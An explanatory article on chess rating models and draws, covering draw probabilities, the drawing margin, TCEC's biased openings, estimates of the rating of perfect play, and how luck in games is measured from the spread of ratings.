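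The model is less trustworthy when the rating gap is large. With the best-fitting parameters, a player rated 3500 would beat a 2500 opponent in only 8 percent of games and draw nearly all the rest. Nobody has results at 1,000-point gaps to test this prediction. It arises because the stronger player's rating also raises the average strength of the pair, which raises the draw term almost as fast as her rating raises her chance of winning. Glickman lists the straight-line dependence on average strength as a limitation of the model.

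### Why the federation chose softer numbers

The federation has used the system since 2023, but with a β₀ of 1.099 and a β₁ of 0.170. With these values, the probability of a draw is 0.6 between two players rated 1500 and 0.8 between two rated 2500. Its congress also voted to leave out the advantage of the white pieces, partly because of fairness concerns.

The federation's officials told Glickman that members would not accept the ratings from the best-fitting version. Many players with old ratings of 2400 or more would have ended up above 3000, a level almost unheard of in slow chess. Ratings would also have been too volatile, since that version allowed a player's strength to drift by about 80 points in a typical quarter, compared with 25 in the adopted version. A draw between two top players would have changed their ratings very little, because the model had predicted it almost with certainty.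 The federation had asked for a new system largely to fix this problem.

The softer parameters produce ratings that better suit the federation's purposes, but they predict draws less accurately. Under them, even two players rated 2900 would draw only 86 percent of their games, while top players actually draw 95 percent. The best-fitting and adopted versions also give the same person different ratings, so the rows of the table are not competing forecasts for the same two people.

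In Glickman's model, a draw is evidence that both players are strong, so two equally rated players who drew would both have gained points. He corrected this in the federation's version by counting a draw as exactly half a point when updating ratings, so such a draw leaves both ratings unchanged.

With the adopted parameters, the ratings still predicted the winners of decisive games well. Of the 17,414 games, 5,149 had a winner, and the player with the better chance won about 85 percent of those. That figure comes largely from weaker players, who play most of the decisive games. It also leaves out draws, and games between two strong correspondence players rarely have a winner.

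### Grandmasters at the board

Grandmasters who play face to face, without engines, draw less often than correspondence players but still draw more than half their games. In a Lichess post of February 2026, *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, the blogger jk_182 estimated their results from ten years of classical games between players rated 2500 or higher. Players rated 2600 drew about 60 percent of their games against each other, and players rated 2750 drew about 67 percent.

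The post puts measured draw rates into the identity from the start of this section. White gets 35 extra rating points for moving first. If White is rated 2600 and Black 2550, the gap becomes 85 points and White's expected score is 0.62. Players at this level and this far apart draw 52.8 percent of their games, which contributes 0.264 to White's expected score. The remaining 0.356 comes from wins, so White wins 35.6 percent of the time and loses 11.6 percent.

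Colour affects the draw rate as well as the score. Against a 2500 player, a 2600 player draws about 45 percent of her games with White. With Black she draws about 60 percent, as often as against players of her own rating. By the post's method, she wins about 46 percent of games with White and 29 percent with Black, while her chance of losing hardly changes. These figures probably slightly overstate the favourite's results, because in the post's data 2700 players also score less than Elo's formula predicts against opponents below 2600.

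The same rating gap can produce very different shares of wins in different player pools. Averaged over the two colours, a 2600 grandmaster beats a 2500 grandmaster in a little over a third of their games, while a 2600 correspondence player beats a 2500 correspondence player in 3 percent.

The split can also change over time within one pool. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that the draw rate in classical chess was about 24 percent from 2015 to early 2020 and about 28 percent from late 2021, while the distribution of ratings hardly changed. The increase was still about four percentage points when they compared games between the same two players with the same colours. Players rated 2000 after the change drew as often as players rated 2144 had before it.

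Elo ratings don't change, on average, when draws replace equal numbers of wins and losses, because every expected score stays the same. White's wins fell by 1.7 percentage points and Black's by 2.5, close enough that expected scores barely changed. A forecaster who used 2019 draw rates for a 2023 tournament would still have had the expected scores about right, but would have predicted too many wins.

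## Why draws become more common as chess play gets stronger

In chess, a small advantage isn't enough to win. A player can leave the opening slightly ahead, stay slightly ahead for sixty moves and still have no way to force checkmate. To win, she needs her advantage to grow past a certain size, and that happens less often against stronger opponents.

### The drawing margin

Chess engines express an advantage as a number, very roughly in pawns, which is positive when White stands better. According to TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, traditional engines put the starting position at +0.15 to +0.20 because White moves first. The drawing margin is the range of advantages that a good defender can still hold to a draw. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) puts the border between a draw and a win at about 1.00. The two figures come from different engines and years, so their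 scales don't match exactly, but the starting position seems to lie well inside the margin.

The margin exists because the rules give the side that is behind several ways to draw. A king and a bishop can't checkmate a lone king, so a player who is a piece ahead may still be unable to win. A defender can sometimes give check forever, or set up a fortress, a position that the attacker can't break into. In the championship's season 27 final, two games ended in a fortress with a rook against a queen, which is normally worth far more, according to a blogger's *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025).

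Even perfect play can't force a win from a position inside the margin. The loser's mistakes have to outweigh the winner's by more than the margin. Stronger players make fewer and smaller mistakes, as Regan and Haworth's comparison of players' moves with a strong program's suggests, so the difference exceeds the margin less often.

An invented example shows how quickly draws increase as mistakes shrink. Suppose a player wins only if the opponent's mistakes over the game add up to at least one pawn more than her own. The difference follows a bell curve that favours the better player by half a pawn on average, with a standard deviation of two pawns. She wins 40 percent of the games, draws 37 percent and loses 23 percent. If both players halve the size of every mistake, the average falls to a quarter of a pawn and the standard deviation to one pawn, and she wins 23 percent, draws 67 percent and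 loses 11 percent. If they halve their mistakes again, she wins 4 percent, draws 95 percent and loses 1 percent.

The ratio of the stronger player's mistakes to her opponent's is the same at every stage. Her wins per loss rise from 1.8 to 3.3, but by the last stage she wins hardly any games because nearly all are drawn. The older threshold model of draws does not reproduce this effect when it assumes the same spread of performances for players at every level.

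The argument also depends on the game. In Go, almost every game has a winner, because a half-point lead is enough to win. In Connect Four, the first player can always win by starting in the centre column and playing perfectly, so better play produces more first-player wins. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (Flick, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), a weak Connect Four program played itself 2,030 times. The first player won 63 percent of the games that began in the centre column and between 32 and 45 percent of those that began in each of the other columns.

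### Checkers has a proof and chess does not

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They built a database with the exact result of every position that has ten pieces or fewer, then searched forward from the starting position until the lines of play reached the database. They didn't need to examine all of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions, because to prove a draw they only had to find, for each side, one reply that avoids losing to each move the other side could make.

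Chess has far too many positions for this method, and nobody has proved its game value. Most experts believe it is a draw, mainly because the best players draw so often. Shortly before January 2021, Stockfish played two matches against Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine. Jeroen Noomen, who selects the openings for the championship's final, reports the results in a blog post (Noomen (2021), in *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available*). In one match the engines started from the normal position and drew all 100 games. In the other they started from roughly balanced openings, won two games each and drew 96. At the top of correspondence chess, about 95 percent of games are drawn.

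A hundred draws out of a hundred is weaker evidence than it looks. Engines tend to repeat themselves when they start from the same position. In an older 100-game test by TCEC, 88 percent of the games between leading engines fell under five of the 500 standard opening codes. The hundred draws may therefore be repeats of a few long games. The results would also look the same if White had a forced win too deep for either engine to find.

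If neither player can find a forced win, the starting position is a draw for practical purposes at their level, so the drawing margin doesn't depend on a proof that chess is a draw with perfect play.

### Weakened engines

If this mechanism is right, an engine playing itself should draw more often as it gets stronger. In an October 2026 preprint, Flick and colleagues had Stockfish 15.1 play 17,400 games against itself at three strength settings, nominally 1320, 2000 and 2500, with both sides at the same setting. At lower settings, Stockfish searches less deeply and sometimes chooses a worse move at random.

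The engine drew 1.1 percent of its games at the lowest setting, 12.8 percent at the middle one and 16.2 percent at the highest. In the games where the experimenters fixed White's opening move, the share White won fell from 51 to 42 percent. White's expected score fell only from about 0.53 to 0.52, because Black also won fewer games.

Flick and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,800 games, using a faster computer and a newly written program to run them. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the draw rates were 18.8, 12.7 and 24.2 percent, so the weakest setting now drew more often than the middle one. The program stopped any game that reached 300 half-moves and counted it as a draw, but the pattern remains if those games are not counted as draws, with rates of 13, 9 and 19 percent. The highest setting drew most often in both experiments, but the results otherwise had little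 in common.

One problem is that the settings don't measure strength very well. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the weakest setting, while the 2500 setting scored only 94 percent and lost 18 long games. Weak play can probably also produce draws. A weak engine may reach a winning position and then fail to win, and 46 of the 113 draws at the lowest setting ended with too little material for either side to give checkmate. The drawing margin doesn't explain draws like these, which should disappear as play improves. Flick and colleagues recorded how the games ended, but they couldn't tell why the pattern changed.

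### Human players after 2020

Results from human games support this more consistently. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found that, before the pandemic, equally rated players drew 27 percent of their classical games at a rating of 1700, 30 percent at 2000 and 40 percent at 2300. But players at different ratings also differ in age, ambition and willingness to agree to a draw. The four-point rise after 2020 is much less affected by these differences, because it also appeared in repeat games between the same two players.

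Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, caused the rise in draws. It was the first version of Stockfish to evaluate positions with a neural network, and it was about 130 rating points stronger than its predecessor, as measured against other engines. It was free and ran on an ordinary laptop. Engines had long been far stronger than people, but players still sometimes doubted their judgement of slow, closed positions. With Stockfish 12, players could take the recommended move as the best one and spend their time working out why. The draw rate in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 was higher than in any month between March 2015 and the pandemic.

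The data contain results but no moves, so Ben-Moshe and Genesove can't see who used an engine or whether anybody made fewer mistakes. The pandemic also moved a lot of chess online and may have changed how people prepare or how much risk they take. The draw rate was still high in late 2023, which counts against the idea that players were merely rusty or cautious when they came back.

If engine preparation did cause the increase, it seems to have helped weaker players most. Players rated 1700 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 1906 had before it, a gain of 206 rating points. For players rated 2000, the gain was 144 points. Favourites may have lost a little as a result. In games between players 200 points apart whose ratings averaged 2000, the favourite's win probability fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the underdog's rose by only half a percentage point and the rest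 became draws. But among pairs who met both before and after the pandemic, the favourite's expected score hardly changed.

### Openings chosen to be unfair

Long before Schaeffer's proof, top checkers players drew so often that tournament organisers began to choose the first three moves by lot and have each player take both sides of the resulting position. The Top Chess Engine Championship does something similar, but its organisers pick the openings deliberately.

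TCEC's final, the Superfinal, lasts 100 games. Noomen supplies 50 opening lines, usually several moves long, and the engines play on from where each line stops. Most of the lines give one side, usually White, a large advantage. The engines play each line twice with colours reversed, so neither benefits overall from having the better side.

Spectators then compare the two games as a pair. If one engine wins with White and draws with Black, it wins the pair 1.5–0.5 and has shown that it handles the position better. If both games are drawn or each engine wins once, the pair ends 1–1 and doesn't show which engine is better. Noomen says he prefers a win for each engine to two draws, since the score is the same and the games are more exciting.

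Strong engines can often draw from slightly worse positions, so TCEC, a championship for chess engines, gives them openings that favour one side more heavily. The weakest engines get openings with no deliberate bias, because they make enough mistakes to produce winners anyway. The bias is low to moderate in the next league up, moderate to high in the Premier Division, and highest in the final. The organisers expect strong, closely matched engines with plenty of thinking time to draw nearly 90 percent of their games from unbiased openings.

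The bias has grown over the years. For the season 14 final, which finished in early 2019, Noomen used openings that engines mostly evaluated between +0.25 and +0.65, according to Vassilis's forum post *Opening selection for the TCEC 14 superfinal* (2019). After season 20 he concluded that any opening Leela put below +0.40 was almost certain to end in a draw. For season 28 he chose lines from 0.90 to 1.10. He used a script to analyse hundreds of candidates and a computer on which both finalists examined each line for seven to ten minutes. Some of this increase may come from changes in how engines scale their evaluations. Evaluations also differ between engines. In season 20, Leela gave one opening +0.43 and Stockfish gave it +1.34.

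### The finals

The table compares the two test matches with recent finals. The finals' results come from Chessdom, a chess news site. Stockfish played Leela in every match except the season 29 final, in early 2026, when it played a newer engine called Reckless.

| Match | Openings | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Stockfish's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test match, reported January 2021 | normal starting position | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
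| Test match, reported January 2021 | roughly balanced | 2 | 96 | 2 | 50 |
| Season 20 final | biased | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53 |
| Season 26 final | heavily biased | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57 |
| Season 27 final | heavily biased | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5 |
| Season 28 final | heavily biased | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5 |
| Season 29 final | heavily biased | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59 |

In the finals, the draw rate fell from 78 percent to 36 percent while the engines got stronger, which is the reverse of what the drawing margin would lead us to expect. The draw rate fell because Noomen's openings start the engines near the edge of the margin, where a small mistake is enough to decide the game, and sometimes beyond it. The draw rates in the finals therefore don't show how often top engines would draw in ordinary chess. The two test matches are a better guide to that, though they are almost six years old.

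The season 20 final gives a rough test of the effect of bias, because Noomen arranged its openings from the least to the most unbalanced. After 70 games Stockfish and Leela had won five each and drawn 60. In the last 30 games Stockfish won nine and Leela three, according to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. A fair coin would give at least nine heads in twelve tosses about 7 percent of the time, so Stockfish's lead in those games could be luck. But season 19 had gone the same way. The scores were level as late as game 51, and then, as the openings became more unbalanced, Leela couldn't match the rate at which Stockfish turned better positions into wins (*The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*).

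Games 93 and 94 of the season 27 final are an example of that conversion. Both began from the same line of the Sicilian Defence. Leela, playing White, ended up two pawns ahead but could only draw. With colours reversed, Stockfish found a win in an endgame with eight pieces left, while Leela still evaluated the position as nearly level. The blogger who followed the match thought Stockfish was clearly better in difficult endgames that Leela misjudged.

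### Has chess suffered a draw death?

Chess players have worried about a "draw death" for about a century. José Raúl Capablanca, world champion in the 1920s, feared that the best players would soon know too much to lose, and he proposed a larger board with extra pieces. His fear has largely come true for modern engines in single games from the normal starting position.

The finals show that strength still matters at the top, though some people conclude otherwise. Stockfish won seven of the twelve finals from season 6 to season 17, and it has won all twelve since. If luck alone had decided those last twelve, a particular engine would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning them all.

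TCEC's organisers defend its biased openings on similar grounds. They point out that if two engines drew 95 games out of 100, the champion might have beaten the runner-up by three wins to two, which could easily be luck. They want more game pairs to have a winner, so that the better engine can build a larger lead.

However, more bias doesn't always produce more such pairs. The next table sorts the openings by the results of their two games. The season 21 counts come from Noomen's blog, the season 23 counts from a later post (Noomen 2022, in *TCEC 23 superfinal book, by GM Matthew Sadler and Jeroen Noomen*), and the season 27 counts from the blogger's summary. For season 29, Chessdom published the results of the first 25 openings.

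| Final | Stockfish won the pair | Opponent won the pair | Both games drawn | One win each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 21 | 17 | 5 | 26 | 2 |
| Season 23 | 19 | 2 | 21 | 8 |
| Season 27 | 21 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Season 29, first half | 8 | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Between seasons 21 and 27 the number of drawn games fell from 74 to 47, but the number of openings in which one engine outscored the other rose only from 22 to 25. Most of the additional decisive games came in pairs where each engine won once. In season 27, for example, Leela won 18 games but lost the return game in 14 of those openings. An opening that is too unbalanced is as little use for comparing engines as one that is too balanced, since any strong engine will win it with the better side. Bias helps most when the opening is close to the line between a draw and a win, and only while at least one engine still makes mistakes, because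 two perfect engines would finish every pair level.

Single games are hard to predict even with the biased openings. Stockfish won only 41 of its 100 games against Reckless. Earlier in the season, it won their eight-game match by only 4.5 to 3.5, according to Chessdom (2026).

How much stronger Stockfish appears also depends on the starting positions. In the season 20 final, in the winter of 2020–21, it beat Leela by 53 to 47, a gap of about 21 Elo points. In the test matches Noomen described that winter, the measured gap was zero, though the versions and hardware may have differed.

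## Skill ceilings and the rating of perfect play

Stockfish and Leela once drew 100 games in a row from the normal starting position, which suggests that engines are close to a ceiling in chess. They could be close to any of three ceilings, and a player can reach one while staying well below another.

A skill ceiling can mean three things. The first is perfect play, which a careful child can manage in tic-tac-toe. The second is the best possible result against a particular opponent, which can be much better than perfect play achieves because it depends on the opponent's mistakes. If an amateur always falls for the same opening trap, the best way to play him is to set that trap, even if it would lose against somebody who saw through it. The third is the highest rating a pool of players can assign, which depends on everyone in the pool. If the other members can sometimes hold the best player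 to a draw, her rating settles a finite distance above theirs, however well she plays.

### A perfect player that finished second

Kai Laskos ran an experiment that separates these ceilings and described it in *Perfect play* (2016), a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess. Programmers have computed tables that give the exact result of every chess position with a few pieces left. Laskos started the games from drawn positions with five pieces. The perfect player was a copy of Stockfish that could look up the tables and searched 20,000 positions per move. Its opponents were three copies without the tables, which searched 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 positions per move. Each of the four played 6,000 games.

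The perfect player won 35 games, drew 5,965 and lost none. It beat every opponent head to head, though it won only one of its 2,000 games against the strongest, the copy that searched 80,000 positions. That copy still finished first, with 3,050.5 points to the perfect player's 3,017.5, because it did better against the two weaker copies. The top two players' ratings differed by only three points, but the margin of error was about one.

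The tables show which moves keep the draw but not which of those moves an opponent will find hardest to answer. Another contributor pointed out that, if chess is a draw, a complete table for the whole game would give the same value to moving the king's pawn two squares and moving a rook's pawn one square. A perfect player therefore needs another way to choose between drawing moves, and its rating depends on how good that method is.

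### Counting the steps in a game

A game's depth is a rough measure of how much room it leaves for skill. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, define it by lining up players so that each one beats the next in at least 60 percent of games. The depth is the length of the longest such line. On the logistic curve, a 60 percent score corresponds to a gap of

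400 × log10(0.6 / 0.4) = 70.4 points

so dividing the rating range from the weakest player to the strongest by 70.4 gives the approximate number of steps.

Cauwet and colleagues report a depth of at least 40 for full-size Go, 16 for chess, 14 for Go on a 9×9 board, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 or 2 for poker. Several of these figures come from a 1980 article by the backgammon writer Bill Robertie. The European rating database gives some support to the figure for full-size Go. A Go player used it to count 13 classes from beginner to top professional level, each scoring 75 percent against the class below. A 75 percent step is 2.7 times as large as a 60 percent step, so the 13 classes amount to about 35 steps of 60 percent. Cauwet and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate and consider 40 reasonable.

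The figure of 14 for small-board Go looks like a mistake. It is based on a range of about 2,200 points between a player that moves at random and the best program on a Go server. Dividing 2,200 by 70.4 gives 31, and getting about 14 requires natural logarithms instead of the specified base-10 logarithms. Small-board Go may therefore not be shallower than chess.

The chess figure also depends on which players are included. Course notes from the University at Buffalo list 11 classes of 200 points from "adult beginner" to world champion, or about 31 steps of 60 percent. Stockfish's lead of nearly 800 points over Carlsen would add another 11. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, was rated more than 1,500 points above the best human players, according to Kenneth Regan's blog post *Truth From Zero?* (2017). That lead is worth about 21 steps. Regan, the Buffalo computer scientist who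 studied move quality with Haworth, attributes the smaller lead of chess programs over humans to draws.

The definition stops making sense if there is no limit on who may take part. Cauwet and colleagues imagine a family of Go players who each begin by spelling out a number with their stones and resign if the opponent has written a lower one. Player 1 then beats player 2, player 2 beats player 3, and so on through an enormous number of steps, although all of them play terribly. Even ordinary programs give unstable results. Cauwet and colleagues also tested Killall-Go, a variant in which White wins by keeping a single stone alive, using versions of one program that differed in how many simulated games they ran before each move. The ratings spanned 774 points when the maximum was 500 simulations, and 1,191 points after a version with 550 was added.

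Depth also measures skill only up to the best player available, so several people have tried to estimate a rating for perfect play to see how much room remains above that player.

### Why the rating has a limit

Elo's scale has no built-in maximum, but a perfect player's rating would still be finite. *God's Chess Rating* (2021), a blog post, shows why by considering a player who moves at random. If this player has about 20 legal moves on each of 20 turns, it will play a perfect game by chance about once in 20^20 attempts. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, the random player will draw that game, so on the logistic curve the perfect player can be rated at most about 10,500 points above the random one.

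That limit is far too loose to be useful, but a better reference player gives a tighter one. If a player scores at least p against every possible opponent, no opponent's rating can exceed that player's by more than

400 × log10((1 − p) / p)

Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, first applied the idea to a grandmaster. He supposed that a 2800 player such as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, could draw one game in fifty against anyone. That 1 percent score allows a rating gap of 798 points, which puts perfect play just under 3600.

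He later used engines as the reference, proposing in the forum thread *Estimated Elo Perfect Play* that the best engines of the day could score at least 10 percent against any opponent, for instance by drawing one game in five. No player could then be rated more than 366 points above them, according to the table based on Elo's normal curve, or 382 points according to the logistic formula. In 2017 the Top Chess Engine Championship rated Stockfish at 3226, so a minimum score of 10 percent would put the upper limit for perfect play at about 3590, and 15 percent would put it at about 3520.

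Regan's engine has to vary its moves a little at random. Otherwise an opponent who had studied it could prepare a position in which it always goes wrong and win the same game every time. His claim also covers every possible opponent, including one that plays imperfectly to exploit the engine. Peter Gerdes, a reader of *Truth From Zero?*, doubted that an engine could do so well, arguing that a player with unlimited computing power could simulate every possible program and steer each game towards the positions where mistakes are most likely. Regan replied that his claim already allows for such an opponent, and that a program scoring over 90 percent against the randomised Stockfish would refute the claim.

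His reply makes clear what the claim means but isn't evidence that it's true. The wide drawing margin makes the claim plausible, because an engine can make small mistakes throughout a game and still draw. Results against other engines are weaker support, since none of them plays perfectly or can pinpoint Stockfish's mistakes.

Regan's estimate of the limit has also risen as engines have improved. In the notes for a seminar he taught, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he says it is plausible that the best engines could score 25 percent against any opponent. That would put the limit about 200 points above Stockfish 17, in the 3800s. Some of the rise may come from the choice of rating list. In 2017, CCRL, another list of engine ratings, rated Stockfish above 3400, about 200 points higher than the championship did. The gap above a named engine is therefore more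 informative than the limit's total rating.

### Extrapolating from mistakes

Regan's other method measures how much worse each of a player's moves was than a strong engine's choice, counting the same loss for less when one side is already far ahead. In his 2012 data the average error per move, measured in pawns, fell from 0.088 for players rated 2200 to 0.057 for players rated 2700. A straight line through the results gives

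rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

so a player with no errors would have a rating of 3571. He later used 3475. The line rests on a 500-point range of human ratings, and he extends it almost 900 points beyond the strongest players in it.

The estimated rating of perfect play depends heavily on how errors are counted. *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016) used Stockfish 7 and Komodo 10 to evaluate 2.9 million positions. Fitting a line to the raw errors put perfect play at 3200 or lower, although both engines were rated above 3300 on CCRL. Discounting errors in lopsided positions raised the estimate to nearly 3400. Both lines fitted the data almost perfectly, so the quality of the fit didn't help in choosing between them.

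The estimated rating of perfect play also depends on the shape of the curve. *A Strange Horizon* (2019), which uses more than 10 million moves, reports that a straight line reaches zero error below 3300 and a slightly curved one near 3500. Regan could also extrapolate how often players choose the engine's top move, but always matching one engine can't be the same as playing perfectly, because top engines agree with each other only about 75 percent of the time. The world's best players match the engine nearly 60 percent of the time, and the rate rises by roughly 1.5 percentage points per 100 rating points, so it would reach 100 percent somewhere above 5000.

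Zero error has a similar problem, because it means only that the judging engine found no mistakes. Regan accepts that his method estimates the rating of perfect play as judged by the engine. He found that stronger engines and deeper searches generally lowered the estimate, which doesn't quite fit one reader's suggestion that the method measures the engine's own rating. In his 2025 notes he puts the strength of his analysis at about 3100 to 3200 and warns that estimates above 3100 need other support. A straight line fitted to data from the second half of 2024 gave 3193, well below the ratings of existing engines.

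### Extrapolating from draws and thinking time

Karlsson, in *Perfect play*, suggested plotting engines' draw rates against their ratings and extending the curve to the rating at which every game is a draw. Another contributor to *Perfect play* tried this with games between engines rated within 20 points of each other and got about 4400. *God's Chess Rating* combines human and engine games and gets 5237, but notes that the real curve should flatten as it approaches 100 percent draws, so this estimate may be far from the true value.

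The method assumes that chess is a draw and that evenly matched players draw every game only when they play perfectly. The second assumption is doubtful because the drawing margin lets two engines draw every game long before they stop making mistakes. If the assumption were true, Stockfish and Leela's 100 draws would mean that both had been perfect since 2021. The draw rate also depends on the length of the games, as Stockfish's official guide points out. The second experiment by Flick and colleagues suggests that it may not rise steadily with strength.

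A third kind of extrapolation uses search depth. An engine with more time looks further ahead, so testers repeatedly double its thinking time and measure how many rating points each doubling adds. The gains shrink, and the rating at which they would reach zero is an estimate of the ceiling. Laskos applied this method to tests of the engine Komodo 9.3 and estimated a ceiling of 4400 to 4800 on the CCRL scale. He had found similar limits for Houdini and Stockfish. But in *Doubling of time control* (2016), contributors fitted Komodo's results with a curve that levels off sooner, which gave a ceiling of 3700 to 3800.

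The two answers differ by 600 points or more because nobody has results from the region where the curves separate. These tests also play an engine against itself, so the gains can vanish because all the games are drawn. Laskos thought an engine rated 3700 to 3800 would almost never lose from the normal starting position.

### Friedel's 4000

The journalist Frederic Friedel, who co-founded the chess company ChessBase, predicts in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026) that no player or machine will ever be rated above about 4000, even on a supercomputer. He argues that chess is essentially a draw, so a player who calculates deeply enough can always draw, and that players reach this point at around 4000.

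Friedel's argument is a good reason to expect a ceiling, but it doesn't show where it is. He calls 4000 his own estimate and gives no calculation for it. The article includes a ChatGPT graph in which ratings level off at 4000, but this isn't independent evidence, because Friedel had asked for a curve with that plateau. A reader who had extrapolated draw rates around 2010 commented that he had got 3800 and that 3700 might now be more accurate.

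| Method | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per move (Regan) | 3475 to 3571, or below 3300 in some versions | The trend among human players continues down to zero error |
| Limit from an engine's minimum score (Regan, 2017) | about 3500 to 3600 | Stockfish scores 10 to 15 percent against anyone |
| The same limit (Regan, 2025) | 3800s | Stockfish scores 25 percent against anyone |
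| Draw rates | 3700 to 5237 | Equal players draw every game only when they are perfect |
| Thinking time | 3700 to 4800 | The gains keep shrinking along the fitted curve |
| Friedel | about 4000 | Chess is a draw, and players can always hold it at about this level |

Ratings on different lists can differ by hundreds of points, so some of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in scale. The lowest estimates are hard to defend now that Stockfish has a rating of about 3653. Regan's 2025 limit seems the most useful of the rest because it depends on a claim about one engine, which somebody could refute by beating that engine, whereas the others extrapolate a curve beyond the data.

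### What extra computing still buys

Making the Stockfish engine 1 percent faster adds 2.10 rating points in games where each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, according to the project's figures, reproduced in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023). In games six times as long, it adds 1.43 points, about a third less.

Larger increases in computation still help a great deal in very fast games. An engine on eight processor threads finished 327 points ahead of the same engine on one thread. But it was 66 points behind a single-threaded copy with eight times as long to think, because splitting a search between threads wastes some of the work. In one test, an older version, Stockfish 8, gained about 90 points from twice the thinking time.

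Better knowledge also brings smaller gains in longer games. *Useful data*, a copy of older project measurements, reports that perfect tables for endings with up to six pieces added about 20 points in the short games and 10.6 in the longer ones. The engines drew about 59 percent of the short games and 71 percent of the longer ones. With more time, the engine without tables makes fewer mistakes in the ending, and a smaller share of those mistakes are large enough to lose the game.

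These gains are in rating points against a nearly identical opponent. They depend on the starting positions used, because top engines with plenty of time draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position.

### Strong opponents and weak ones

Near the ceiling, improving gains a player little against other strong players because there are few mistakes left to remove. Suppose again that the drawing margin is one pawn. In this invented example, a grandmaster's mistakes total three pawns a game, an engine's total 0.4 and a perfect player makes none. The engine beats the grandmaster by 2.6 pawns, and the perfect player beats him by 3. The perfect player and the engine draw because the difference between them is only 0.4. Removing the engine's last mistakes would therefore win it no extra games against either opponent.

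Real mistakes vary from game to game, so in practice the perfect player would sometimes beat the engine. It might win more often by choosing positions in which the engine is likely to go wrong. Perfect play doesn't require choosing positions this way, so it doesn't by itself produce the best possible result against a particular opponent.

None of this helps the weaker player. The grandmaster loses because his own mistakes add up to three pawns, and they hurt him just as much when his opponent can't improve any further. According to a copy of the Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people can't draw or win often enough against Stockfish for anyone to measure the gap in strength accurately.

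## Luck, and how many games it takes to overcome it

An amateur has almost no chance against Stockfish, but in a game with dice or shuffled cards he can play just as badly and still win if he gets lucky rolls or cards. His opponent can't prevent all of these wins by playing better, but they matter less the more games the two play.

### Mixing coin flips into a game

The simplest model of luck decides some games by skill and the rest by a coin flip. Let c, the chance share, be the fraction of games that the coin decides, and let E be the favourite's expected score in the others. Her expected score overall is

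(1 − c)E + c/2

because she averages half a point from each coin flip. Even a perfect player who wins every game of skill can't average more than 1 − c/2.

| Chance share | Favourite who would score 0.91 without luck | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

If a coin flip decides three games in four, a favourite's expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.60 per game, and winning every game the coin doesn't decide would add only about 0.02. Over a long match, she can still be nearly certain to come out ahead. With an expected score of 0.60 and no draws, she would win a 101-game match about 98 percent of the time.

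A rating system based only on results can't distinguish games decided by luck from games decided by skill. It rates a favourite who scores 0.60 only 72 points above her opponent, even if her skill alone would justify a gap of 400. Luck therefore narrows the gaps between ratings, but it puts no visible limit into Elo's formula, which still allows expected scores close to 1.

Suppose A is 400 points better than B in skill, B is 400 points better than C, and a coin flip decides three games in four. A scores 0.60 against B, and B scores 0.60 against C. From those results, Elo's formula puts A 144 points above C and predicts that A will score 0.70 against C. A's real expected score against C is 0.62, since no player's expected score in this game can exceed 0.625. If A and C also play each other, the ratings settle at values that overestimate A's expected score against C and underestimate it against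 B.

### Measuring luck from the spread of ratings

Many countries regulate games of chance more strictly than games of skill, so courts have to decide which kind a game is. *Measuring skill and chance in games* (Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler, 2020) looks for a test that would work for any game. It uses the standard deviation of players' ratings to measure how much skill affects results, because everyone's rating stays near the starting value when luck decides most games.

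They started every player at 0 and updated the ratings match by match with Elo's formula. For each game they chose the K-factor that minimized the squared forecasting errors. The best K was 104 for Go, 57 for chess and only 5 for two-player poker. In a game of pure chance it would be close to zero, because the result of one match doesn't help predict the next. They measured the spread of ratings among "regulars", players with at least 25 matches in the data. As a check, they replaced every result in three of their datasets with a coin flip, and the spread among regulars fell below 0.6 points.

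The data included 4.25 million chess games from 2000 to 2016, men's professional tennis since 1968, Go games from an online server, and card, dice and puzzle games from a large European gaming website. The poker data covered 191,704 two-player online tournaments. In each, both players paid $3.50 to enter, received equal stacks of chips and played until one of them had all the chips. Each tournament counted as one match, although it usually took many hands.

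To define "mostly chance", the researchers replaced a random half of the results in the chess data with coin flips and rated the players again. The simulated flips produced draws as often as real chess does. They called this "50%-chess" and classed any game with a narrower spread of ratings as mostly chance. A stricter benchmark, a simulated game in which the better player wins every match that the coin doesn't decide, gave a much wider spread of 123 points.

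| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Men's tennis | 218.8 | 77.9% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Skat (a German card game) | 29.4 | 54.2% | 65 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |
| Crazy eights, two players | 15.2 | 52.2% | 239 |

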